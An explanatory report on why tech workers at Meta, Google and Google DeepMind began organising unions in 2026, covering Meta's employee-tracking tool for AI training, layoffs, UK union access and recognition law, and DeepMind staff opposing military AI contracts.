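# Why tech workers are turning to unions over AI

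## What was reported in July 2026, and how unions work in tech

On 21 July 2026 the Guardian published an analysis headed "How AI may drive union-resistant tech workers to the bargaining table". It reported that more tech workers were organising, including UK staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and at Google DeepMind, a London-based AI laboratory. They were organising because of fears about workload, control at work and AI-linked layoffs, which are job cuts that the employer, the workers or the press connect with AI, whether or not AI caused them.

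A month before the Guardian's report, Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, described protest flyers in Meta's US offices and a vote by DeepMind staff in the UK to unionise. She also described a less well-known dispute at Oracle, the business software company. In April, more than 600 people whom Oracle had laid off signed a joint letter asking for higher severance pay and longer health cover. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent them, but nothing happened. One organiser said that their requests went through a ticketing portal and that an anonymous HR representative replied without explanation. Because the group behind the letter was not a recognised union, Oracle could decline to deal with the workers as a group.

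### Joining, access and recognition

A trade union (in the US, a labor union) is an association of workers who pay dues and act together in dealing with employers. It advises its members and can call a strike within legal limits. In Britain, union officials can also accompany a member to a disciplinary or grievance hearing, even at a company that refuses to deal with unions. A union's main role is collective bargaining, in which it negotiates with an employer on behalf of a whole group of workers, including those who aren't members.

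Journalists and organisers use the word "unionise" loosely. It can mean that some staff have joined a union, that a union has won permission to recruit in the building, or that the employer now negotiates with the union. Treating these very different achievements as the same causes much confusion about tech unions.

A worker can join a union by signing up and paying dues, without the employer's agreement or knowledge. From 1 January 2027, employers in Great Britain, including those that don't deal with any union, must give workers a written statement of their right to join one (McDonald, 2026, *Statement of Trade Union rights*). But a union may have many members at a company and still have no formal say there.

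An access agreement lets a union enter a workplace, or contact its staff, to recruit and organise. Until recently British unions had no general right to do this. In its consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2025), the government said access had depended for too long on ad hoc arrangements. A new statutory right came into force on 30 October 2026, and the law firm Hill Dickinson explains it in a guide for employers, *New trade union workplace access rights from October 2026* (2026). A union can ask for physical entry, digital access, or both. Digital access may mean an online meeting, or that the employer forwards the union's messages to staff. On the standard terms, officials may have access up to once a week for up to two years. Managers may not attend the meetings uninvited or question staff afterwards about what anyone said, and workers who attend in working time keep their full pay.

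An access agreement does not oblige the employer to negotiate. Hill Dickinson says such agreements contain no collective bargaining provisions, but adds that new members recruited this way make a later request for bargaining more likely. Two agreements of this kind were signed in the autumn of 2026. Meta signed its first in the UK in September, allowing the union Prospect to speak directly to the company's 5,000 UK employees, according to Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union*. Prospect already had members at Meta by then. Google followed at the start of November and opened its UK offices, including King's Cross in London, to Prospect's recruiters, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, presented the deal as a victory for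 the union. It helps Prospect recruit but does not give Google's staff collective bargaining.

A union cannot negotiate over matters such as pay and holiday until the employer recognises it, according to the UK government's guide *Employers: recognise a trade union*. Recognition means that the employer accepts, by agreement or by legal order, that it will bargain with the union. Outside tech, it is normal for a large British company to recognise a union. *Union access means better workplaces* (2026), from the TUC, the federation to which most UK unions belong, lists Airbus, Rolls-Royce, Tesco and John Lewis among the firms that do.

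The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a recognised union can also ask the employer for information it needs for bargaining, which here covers the whole continuing relationship and not only a particular round of talks. These requests must accord with good industrial relations practice. The employer must also inform the union's representatives, and where appropriate consult them, on certain matters set by law. Even with the limit on requests, these rights contrast clearly with Oracle's ticketing portal.

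Recognition always applies to a bargaining unit, the defined group of workers for whom the union would bargain. It might be every UK employee of a company, or only the engineers at one site. The government's guide gives the example of a unit that includes technical and skilled staff but not managers. The union has to show its support within that group. A union may have strong support among AI researchers but weak support across the company, so the union and the employer often have reason to define the unit differently.

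An employer that agrees to bargain with a union grants voluntary recognition. If the employer is unwilling, UK law can impose statutory recognition after a set procedure. The basic principle, according to the official guide *Statutory Recognition*, is that the union gets recognition if a majority of workers in the bargaining unit want it and the application meets certain legal tests. Often, the union starts the legal procedure and the employer then settles, which officials sometimes call "semi-voluntary" recognition. Statutory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, a list that does not include AI.

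Two public bodies handle the process in Great Britain. Acas, which is publicly funded, helps employers and unions reach agreement. Acas says its conciliators can help the two sides agree on recognition and on the bargaining unit, check how many members the union has there, or conduct a ballot. If the two sides cannot agree, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides applications for statutory recognition, and since October 2026 it has also ruled on disputes over access. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the CAC is an independent tribunal that ministers cannot direct, and each of its panels has a chair, one member from the employers' side and one from the workers' side.

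In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that runs union elections and enforces private-sector labor law. Employers can recognize a union voluntarily. If an employer refuses, the union usually seeks recognition by winning an NLRB election.

### The unions

United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW) is the tech branch of the UK's Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose traditional members deliver the post and maintain the telephone network. Bansal reports that Meta staff in London who began to organise in spring 2026 contacted every union they could and teamed up with UTAW. The CWU also has plans for the new access right. *CWU’S APPROACH TO NEW ACCESS RIGHTS* (2026), from the CWU Eastern No5 Branch, reproduces a circular inviting branches to send information on "target companies" to a central address, so the union can share it with the relevant part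 of its organisation.

Prospect is a union for professional and technical staff. It represents more than 160,000 workers across the UK, Telecompaper reports, and is recruiting at Meta and Google. Unite is trying to recruit the same Meta employees. It is one of the country's largest unions, a general union with members in manufacturing, transport and many other industries.

In the US, the main union organising tech workers is the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which began with telephone workers and now organises in several other trades. Google workers formed the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) as part of it in 2021. The AWU runs campaigns, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not recognise it for collective bargaining and so has no duty to negotiate with it as the workforce's representative.

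### Why tech workers stayed out

For most of the industry's history, few programmers wanted a union. They earned well, and large companies paid many of them partly in shares, so a rising share price could be worth more to an engineer than a negotiated pay rise. Anyone who disliked a job could leave it. Sarthak, a software developer at Deliveroo, told UKTN (*Could trade unions be gaining ground in the UK’s tech industry?*) that the sector used to have so many jobs that a person who lost one could always find another. The Meta organiser in London whom Bansal interviewed said that, until recently, most colleagues had thought high pay with some chance of a layoff was a fair deal.

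Culture was also an obstacle to organising. In a 2020 history of the tech worker movement for Logic magazine, Ben Tarnoff wrote that the industry had long been hostile to organised labour and even "to the idea of labor itself". Some workers at a San Francisco organising forum told the Californian public broadcaster KQED, for its report *The latest tech disruption*, that their employers' nondisclosure agreements discouraged staff from talking to the press or to people at other companies.

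Ronil Hira, a political scientist at Howard University who has followed the tech labour market for two decades, thinks the picture of the comfortable, mobile engineer never fitted most tech workers. A majority of them work outside Silicon Valley, many in the back offices of banks and insurers. Hira told KQED, in *Tech worker organizing is nothing new but actually forming unions is*, that many face stagnant pay, temporary contracts, the threat of outsourcing and little say over their conditions. Labour conflict is not new to the Valley either. KQED describes a 1992 strike at Versatronex, a chip manufacturing plant, led by women and people of colour. The workers reluctant to unionise were mainly well-paid engineers at prominent firms. The evidence for why they were reluctant is mostly interviews and informed opinion, which make each cause plausible but don't show which mattered most.

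The job market has since tightened. In *Trouble in paradise?*, an introduction to a journal issue on tech work, Niebler, Thaa and colleagues (2025) write that software jobs were seen as a "safe haven" through the financial crisis and the pandemic. They contrast that reputation with the US layoffs of recent years, the sector's largest since the dot-com bubble burst.

### From military contracts to layoffs

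Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher who studies collective action by tech workers, told Bansal that their recent organising has come in waves. From roughly 2014 to 2019, she said, workers organised mostly around issues outside their own employment: immigration policy, government contracts, and race and gender discrimination.

The best-known episode came in 2018, when Google had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to develop AI that would analyse video and so improve drone targeting. The Mozilla Foundation recounts that more than 3,100 employees signed a petition against the contract and some resigned in public protest. Google hesitated, then announced after two more months of organising that it would not renew the contract. The workers got their way without a recognised union or any right to bargain over what Google sold to whom. This suggests that collective pressure can move a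 company on the military use of AI, and that the pressure need not come from a union.

Later in 2018 Google staff walked out of offices around the world over sexual harassment. The organisers deliberately used the language of organised labour. Logic reports that they placed themselves in a movement with teachers and fast food workers, and included contractors in their demands at a time when more than half of Google's workforce had contract or temporary jobs. In 2019 tech workers, students and members of the public joined the #NoTechForICE campaign to petition companies to end their contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency.

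Employers retaliated against many who took part in such protests, or ignored them. Mazo thinks this taught the workers that they and their bosses had different goals. From 2019 to 2022, more of the activity concerned working conditions. Workers ran projects to make salaries public, wrote letters demanding that employers reinstate fired workers, and tried to form unions. In 2019, software engineers at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh formed the first recognised majority union of their profession in the US. The Alphabet Workers Union followed two years later. The New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technical staff, is now among the country's largest tech worker unions.

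Mazo dates the present wave to the rolling layoffs that began in late 2022. She also attributes it to AI companies' promises that their products would raise productivity and automate programming, which in her view gave employers a justification for cutting staff. Workers "feel much more precarious" than they did five or ten years ago, she told Bansal. Her periods overlap, and older motives persist. DeepMind's staff voted to unionise in 2026 in the hope of stopping military uses of AI, the same grievance as in 2018. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza in 2023, then joined the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) lists both immigration enforcement and AI as new reasons to organise. AI is therefore one cause of the current organising, and some tech workers already had organising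 experience before it became an issue.

### Where the sides part

People who want unions in tech have different goals. Supporters at Meta and in Google's wider workforce mostly want protection for their own jobs, workload and privacy. The organisers at DeepMind want a say in how governments and armies use the AI they build. Employers oppose both groups, as do colleagues who doubt that a union would do them any good, and the unions have divisions of their own.

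Some of this is a disagreement about values, but much of it depends on facts. If AI is not causing the job cuts, a union that bargains over AI may be addressing the wrong problem. If AI has made work lighter, or has not changed monitoring much, the complaint about control is much weaker. Even if all the grievances are real, there are still questions about whether tech workers can win recognition from companies that oppose it, what those companies would then have to bargain over, and how much pressure a workforce with so few union members can apply.

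## The case for a union to protect jobs, workload and privacy: staff at Meta and Google

Organisers at Meta and Google argue that staff used to accept some risk of a layoff in return for high pay, and that their employers have made this bargain much worse. The worker who began the union drive at Meta's London office told Bansal that Meta now also subjected staff to "invasive monitoring", had them train "questionable" AI models and treated them with "no dignity".

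Supporters of a union argue that good work no longer protects an engineer, because highly profitable companies now cut thousands of jobs at a time. They say those who stay have to do more, and faster, while the employer watches them more closely. No employee can negotiate over this alone, in their view, because the employer decides it for everyone at once. The organisers at Meta UK make this last point in a statement that opens an issue of *Workers and Machines*, a TUC newsletter on technology at work: "As individuals, we have little power compared to a large company".

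Workers also can no longer rely on threatening to leave for another job as they once did, according to Dan Freedman, who has been a software engineer at Google for 14 years and belongs to the Alphabet Workers Union. "Everything feels so much more fragile," he told Bansal. Union supporters think that if resignations no longer worry the employer, workers need a collective way to apply pressure.

The case for a union does not depend on proof that AI has taken anyone's job. A worker could accept that a company had sound commercial reasons for job cuts and still want severance pay, fair warning and limits on what the employer records. But the case requires that the insecurity and monitoring be real, and its supporters most often cite Meta in the spring of 2026 as an example.

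### Tracking and layoffs at Meta

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing a new tool called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on their work computers. The tool would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots, according to *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026). Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks for a person. Its models were good at research and coding but still clumsy with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to an internal announcement quoted in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026).

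Meta told staff that the data was "not used for any other purpose", according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the models would "learn from watching really smart people do things".

MCI recorded only what employees did on a list of sites and applications that Meta had chosen. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ says the list included hundreds of websites, among them Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack. Employees worried that the tool would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents along with their work.

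Meta installed the software only on the computers of US-based employees, not those of UK or EU staff, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. In an Irish Examiner opinion article, *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions*, Darragh Golden writes that such tracking would probably breach the EU's data protection regulation, whereas the US has no federal limits on how employers monitor workers. He adds that even European rights are harder to enforce without a union.

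Meta's American employees could not refuse to be tracked. "There is no option to opt out," wrote Andrew Bosworth, the company's head of technology, as quoted in The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

Opponents of the tool wrote to Zuckerberg and the rest of Meta's leadership, demanding that Meta collect no computer-use data from permanent staff, contract workers or interns to train AI. A copy of their petition is online as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The signatories said that when employees asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out, nobody produced a completed one. They also alleged that executives could opt out, and took this as evidence that the leadership had little confidence in the safeguards.

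The signatories thought MCI would inevitably capture Social Security numbers and health information. They cited a €91 million fine that the Irish data regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text. But their main objection, which better security would not have resolved, was that no company should take its employees' data for AI training without their consent.

In the same week that Meta introduced MCI, it announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Meta would record many of the remaining employees to improve its software, and some employees feared that they were training their own replacements. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them.

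Meta's own planning gave this fear some basis. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a Reuters investigation of an internal plan called Project OT. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work, and many teams would shrink by 60% through layoffs and transfers. The plan doesn't establish that AI caused the cuts Meta actually made, but employees who suspected that managers were considering such changes were right.

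On 12 May, Meta employees put up flyers in at least five US offices. Colleagues found them in meeting rooms, at vending machines and in restrooms (The Next Web, 2026). The flyers called MCI an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and directed readers to the petition. Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, under which "workers are legally protected when they choose to organize" (Reuters, republished by Daily Maverick, 2026). The Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union.

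Meta made the layoffs on 20 May. Common Dreams reports that more flyers appeared on office walls that day, and that one engineer urged colleagues to sign because it was "not too late to pump the brakes". Shortly before, Meta had moved thousands of employees into AI teams, and some of them told Bansal that their new work involved labelling data for Meta's models. She saw an internal chat in which one wrote: "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?" A few chat messages are a poor measure of morale in a company with tens of thousands of staff, and Meta did not respond to Bansal's request for comment. The job cuts and the existence of MCI are not in dispute, but the accounts of how people felt and what the transferred staff were doing come from workers.

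IBTimes UK's *Meta Sued Over AI Layoffs* (2026) reports a more serious allegation from a July lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs say that Meta used AI tools in choosing whom to lay off and that the layoffs disproportionately affected people who were pregnant, disabled or on medical leave. The article's headline links the lawsuit to keystroke tracking. If Meta did use tracking data in the layoffs, its assurance that it used MCI data only for training was false. But the allegation is unproven, and the organisers' case against MCI does not depend on it.

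### What the petition changed

Meta partly relaxed its tracking of employees at the start of June, by which time more than 1,500 people had signed the petition. In a memo, it told staff they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and that some could ask for an exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* quotes Meta's statement in the memo that "we have heard your concerns about personal data on work devices". Meta also mentioned worries about battery life and employees' wish for more control over when the tool recorded.

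In the memo, Meta defended its original privacy protections, saying they had gone through "several layers of risk review". This seems to conflict with the petitioners' account, although both could be accurate if Meta carried out reviews but did not show them to staff.

The petitioners were not satisfied. They wanted Meta to scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever", and signatures passed 1,600 by mid-June.

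Later that month Meta paused the programme for a different reason. On 18 June the company learned that the recordings were open to employees who should not have been able to see them. Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, confirmed the date and said that a first attempt to fix the fault had failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. An employee had filed a high-priority incident report. On 22 June Meta announced that it was halting MCI while it investigated, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports.

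Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, citing Business Insider, reports that the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and data about employees' performance. The University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* includes a statement from Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton, who said the company had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed".

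Meta kept MCI running through two months of protest and suspended it only when the data leaked, so the petition should not be credited with the suspension. It probably did win the pause button and the exemptions. Meta introduced these after Bosworth had ruled out any opt-out, and said it was responding to staff concerns. The leak also strengthened the petitioners' case, because they had warned of unauthorised disclosure. Within weeks of their first flyers, everyone at the company could read recordings of staff.

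In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Meta said it had not cancelled MCI permanently and indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, which is only about 2% of the staff if 8,000 jobs were a tenth of Meta's workforce. But signing carried some risk, since most names on the public copy appear with a job title. People who agreed with the petition but feared for their jobs may not have signed.

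Supporters of a union see this outcome as weak because all of it depends on Meta's goodwill. The company can restart MCI when it likes, and no agreement with staff stops it from withdrawing its promise of a choice. A dispute at Build Rocket Boy, a British games studio, shows a similar limit to informal pressure. The TUC newsletter reports that management secretly installed monitoring software on work devices, then removed it after 40 people joined in a grievance. Management still refuses to tell them what it collected or why, and the IWGB Game Workers Union has begun legal action.

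A poll of more than 1,500 Americans by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, suggests that workers trust unions more than lawmakers or employers to protect them from AI. Nearly two in five workers, still a minority, trusted unions to fight for these protections, while 17% trusted Democratic lawmakers, 10% trusted Republicans and 6% trusted their own employer, according to Gizmodo's *It Seems Like a Great Time for Meta and Amazon Devs*. The AFL-CIO has an obvious interest in the result, and the poll was not specifically about tech workers.

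### The union drive at Meta in the UK

UTAW's London campaign started with one Meta employee who decided they had to either quit or organise. The employee changed their name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began talking to colleagues. The group that formed set up a recruitment website at Leanin.uk, a joke about *Lean In*, the career advice book by Meta's former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg.

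A UTAW representative confirmed the campaign to Reuters in May. "Meta's workers are paying the price for management's reckless and expensive bets," the representative said, citing job cuts, "draconian surveillance" and the requirement to train AI systems. The surveillance complaint applies less directly to the British employees UTAW is trying to recruit, because MCI, the best-documented example of monitoring at Meta, ran only on the computers of US staff. British employees could still reasonably fear that something like it would reach them, and they could object to how the company treated their American colleagues.

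The campaign's formal aim is union recognition, and Golden writes that the organisers intend to apply to the Central Arbitration Committee once enough employees have joined. The London organiser described the goal more broadly to Bansal, as enough support to "actually change what the company is doing".

The organiser told colleagues that the union needed only 500 sign-ups to win recognition, which is about a tenth of Meta's 5,000 or so UK employees. But recognition requires the support of a majority in the bargaining unit, and 500 supporters would be a majority only if the unit had fewer than 1,000 workers. The organiser may have been thinking of the smaller share of members that a union needs before it can apply. In that case, 500 sign-ups could start the legal process but would not be enough on their own to win recognition.

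In June the organiser reported a "good number" of sign-ups after a few weeks and hoped to go "from hundreds to thousands". No later membership figure is public. By December 2026 there was also no public sign that UTAW had asked Meta for recognition, although it had announced such requests elsewhere. In June it published one from British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and said that a substantial majority of the foundation's UK employees were already members (UTAW, *UK Wikipedia Workers seek union recognition*, 2026). The most likely reason for the lack of an announcement at Meta is that support there is still well below that level. Meanwhile a different union, Prospect, obtained the September access agreement and can now recruit the same employees with the company's permission.

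UTAW is also making its case nationally. At the Labour Party's autumn conference, it launched an inquiry into generative AI and tech work, drawing on the experience of members who build, manage and use the technology. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026) summarises the inquiry as a warning of "a world of work made worse in every way by AI". That is too sweeping even for some of the union's allies. The TUC newsletter accepts that AI is saving software engineers and others real time and making them more productive, but objects to how the gains are shared. The TUC wants employers to negotiate over AI so that workers benefit through higher wages or shorter hours. It argues that employers have a reason to agree, because AI tools work badly when staff resent them.

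Some of the people most exposed to Meta's decisions work for its contractors. Covalen, an Irish contractor, supplies Meta with content moderators, who review distressing posts and have helped to train Meta's AI tools. More than 700 Covalen staff face redundancy, and Golden attributes most of these losses to AI. In an open letter, the workers complained that they faced redundancy even though they had "met targets, adapted to constant change" and moved between projects when asked.

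Workers at Covalen have gone further than anyone at Meta itself. Members of the Communications Workers' Union, the Irish union that organises there, went on strike in January and again in May to demand collective bargaining. But Irish law has no equivalent of statutory recognition, so Covalen can lawfully refuse, and its workers have a weaker legal route to recognition than their better-paid colleagues in London.

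### Google's job-security campaign

The Alphabet Workers Union's elected executive board responded to the cuts at Meta by calling on tech workers everywhere to organise, NABET-CWA's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* reports. The board wrote that tech workers might feel powerless against market forces but were the people "best positioned to do something about it". The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026) includes the board's reason, which was that the products that earn Meta and Google their profits "don't exist without our labor". The statement ended with "Don't mourn, organize!", an old slogan of the American labour movement.

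The layoffs at Meta happened in the same week as Google I/O, where Google presents new products. Members of the union took clipboards to Google's site in Mountain View, California, and asked employees queuing for a demonstration day to sign a petition called Googlers for Job Security.

Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, dates the campaign to January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people "overnight". Alphabet has cut more than 14,000 jobs since the start of that year, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), so most of the cuts came in that first round. Smaller cuts have continued. Google let go between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers in the first part of 2026, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026).

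On 16 July dozens of employees rallied on the Mountain View campus and delivered the petition, with more than 4,500 signatures, to the office of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Koul called it "the largest piece of employee feedback" that Google had ever received about job security. The signatories still make up only a little more than 2% of a workforce of over 190,000.

The petitioners want Google to offer voluntary exit packages across the company before it dismisses anyone. Employees who are willing to leave can then resign in return for a payment, which reduces the number Google has to dismiss. The petitioners also want guaranteed severance pay for anyone it does dismiss.

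They also ask that people be able to take their severance as a longer period of paid leave instead of a lump sum. In the US, health insurance often comes with the job, and the right to live in the country may depend on it too. People on paid leave are still employed, so they keep their insurance and have more time to find another visa sponsor. Speakers at the rally described colleagues who had lost their visa sponsorship when they were laid off. One told of a worker who arrived with a four-year-old for "take your child to work day" and found that the job was gone.

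The remaining demand is that Google end its performance review system, Googler Reviews and Development, or GRAD. Employees say it grades them on a curve and managers have to fill quotas for each rating. If so, someone on a strong team must get a low rating however well everyone works, and that person may be more likely to lose their job in the next round of layoffs. Google denies that it forces ratings into a set distribution, and says it assesses people on their own performance, role and level. Neither side has published figures on ratings, which would do much to settle the dispute.

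Koul's strongest argument at the rally was that Google's managers had described each round of cuts as a difficult decision in the face of economic headwinds, while the company's value rose from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion. Alphabet's latest quarterly operating income was $39.7 billion, 30% more than a year before. These figures make it hard to argue that Google cannot afford severance pay or a voluntary scheme, which make up most of what the petitioners are asking for. They don't show that Google needed every job it cut, since a profitable company may still want fewer people in one area and more in another.

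Workload is part of why people join, though it isn't among these demands. Google now has what Freedman calls an AI mandate. He described the pressure to Bansal as "a vice from both sides", because staff must do more work and must use a tool that he thinks doesn't work. He said leaders used to value careful engineering but now tell people to "ship it now". This is the account of one engineer, who is a union member. He also said that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. The union started with layoffs, he explained, because once employees know how the company will handle their jobs, "then we can start making more powerful demands".

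Google has not publicly answered the petition. It did not respond to KQED, or immediately to TechSpot, and it has not confirmed that AI was responsible for its job cuts. Pichai did not meet the delegation that delivered the petition. Union leaders told KQED that they had a productive conversation with a member of his staff, but TechSpot reports Koul as saying that they mostly met closed doors, although the staff member agreed to pass the petition on.

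The union nevertheless claims a partial success, saying that Google has offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees since the campaign began. If that number is right, over a third of the workforce has had the option that the petitioners want for everyone. The campaign may have encouraged the offers, but Google could also have had its own reasons to prefer volunteers, who leave with less bitterness and bad publicity. Because the offers are not part of any agreement with the union, Google is free to skip them the next time it cuts jobs.

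## The case for a union to limit how AI is used: Google DeepMind

The organisers at Google DeepMind have the same parent company as the petitioners in Mountain View, but they are campaigning mainly about what Google does with their work. They help build Gemini, Google's main AI model, and they don't want armed forces to use the company's AI for killing or surveillance.

The organisers have concluded that the usual ways of objecting no longer work. DeepMind staff have signed letters, argued with managers and resigned, but Google has kept making military agreements. When someone resigns over a contract, it stays in place and the company has one fewer objector. Google's published principles offered no protection because the company could delete them without asking anyone. So the organisers want Google to make its commitments to a union, which could object on behalf of everyone if the company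 broke them. They also believe that people who build a technology share responsibility for its uses and are therefore entitled to a real say in them.

John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, told WIRED that the drive was about "holding Google to its own ethical standards", according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. This is a shrewd argument, because Google once made the central promise that the organisers want it to restore.

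Job security is a secondary concern at DeepMind. A DeepMind employee quoted in WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* expected a recognised union to demand an end to Google's contract with the Israeli military, more openness about how customers use its AI, and then "some sort of assurance" about layoffs that automation makes possible. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years, which probably explains why layoffs are less of a concern there than at Meta. But staff told her that they should organise now, before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

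### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon agreement

After the protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It still took on government work that many employees disliked. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud storage to its public bodies. Google has said that its work for Israel is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". But *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, could use all of Google's cloud AI tools. These included face detection and object tracking.

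Some organisers think it hardly matters which account is right. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* quotes a DeepMind employee who said that even if Israel used the technology only for administration, it would make what the employee called a genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that the contracts violated Google's own AI principles. They could no longer make that argument after February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a blog post that accompanied the change.

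The union drive began that month, according to WIRED. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the CWU. One employee later recalled that when they joined the company, staff had "made a big deal about the principles, the red lines".

Opposition grew a year later, when Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work. In late April 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse the work. Quartz (2026) reports that more than 18 were senior staff, including vice presidents. The signatories also asked Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board, including employees, to assess any military deal. They thought that rejecting all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not be associated with serious harm, according to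 International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. Their reasoning is understandable, because most of Google's engineers could not check what a customer did with a model on a secret network.

Google signed anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Breese says this includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Google's spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Critics of the deal said few of its limits were enforceable. Staff had already seen Google withdraw one statement of this kind, so another was unlikely to reassure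 them.

Some employees gave up on persuasion and left. Alex Turner, a researcher, resigned after months of internal campaigning. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that the campaign first sought to stop Google from selling cloud services to US homeland security agencies, whose officers had killed at least two people that January. It then expanded to oppose Google signing a military AI deal without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

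These events support the organisers' claim that letters and resignations have stopped working, though there is more than one possible reason. Thousands of employees signed the Maven petition, while a little over 600 signed the April 2026 letter. Google may have ignored the later letter because fewer people signed it, in which case a union with equally few supporters would fare no better. Refusing the Pentagon has also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others have made similar agreements, and when rival AI company Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google would face the same risk whether it refused because of a union or a petition.

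Current and former employees also told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power since 2018, and one DeepMind researcher saw a union as a way of "restoring that leverage". In the researcher's view, employees could draw attention to a controversial project and make it too damaging for the company to continue, but they had never had direct control over such decisions.

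The victory of 2018 did not end Project Maven, which carried on without Google. Computer Weekly notes that the US has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war. If Google withdrew from its present contracts, other companies could probably replace it there too. The organisers can answer that DeepMind's models are not so easily replaced. They can also answer that they are morally responsible for their own work, even if the wars go on unchanged.

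### An earlier claim at Google UK

The CWU and Unite had already tried to win recognition at Google for other reasons. In Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, the two unions cite the mass layoffs of 2023, continuing reorganisations, pay, the GRAD appraisal system and the handling of grievances, but not military contracts. Any Google employee in the UK could sign the accompanying *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which sought bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

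On 21 November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee listed an application from the two unions concerning Google UK Limited. Its *CAC Outcome* (2025) page lists a document on the application's progress but no decision, so it is unclear from the page whether the committee rejected the application, the unions withdrew it or the case is still open. The application had not led to recognition by 5 May 2026, when Google said that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

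The DeepMind claim came afterwards and concerns a smaller group. Google has about 7,000 employees in the UK, so a union seeking to represent all of them would need thousands of supporters, compared with hundreds at DeepMind. This may be one reason the unions turned to DeepMind's staff, who share a strong grievance. Success there would still leave most of Google's British staff without a recognised union.

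### The vote and the request for recognition

At the start of May 2026, UTAW members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking voluntary recognition. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that on 5 May the unions made public a letter asking Google to recognise the CWU and Unite jointly. Google had ten working days to agree, refuse or offer to negotiate. In the letter, Chadfield hoped that "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary".

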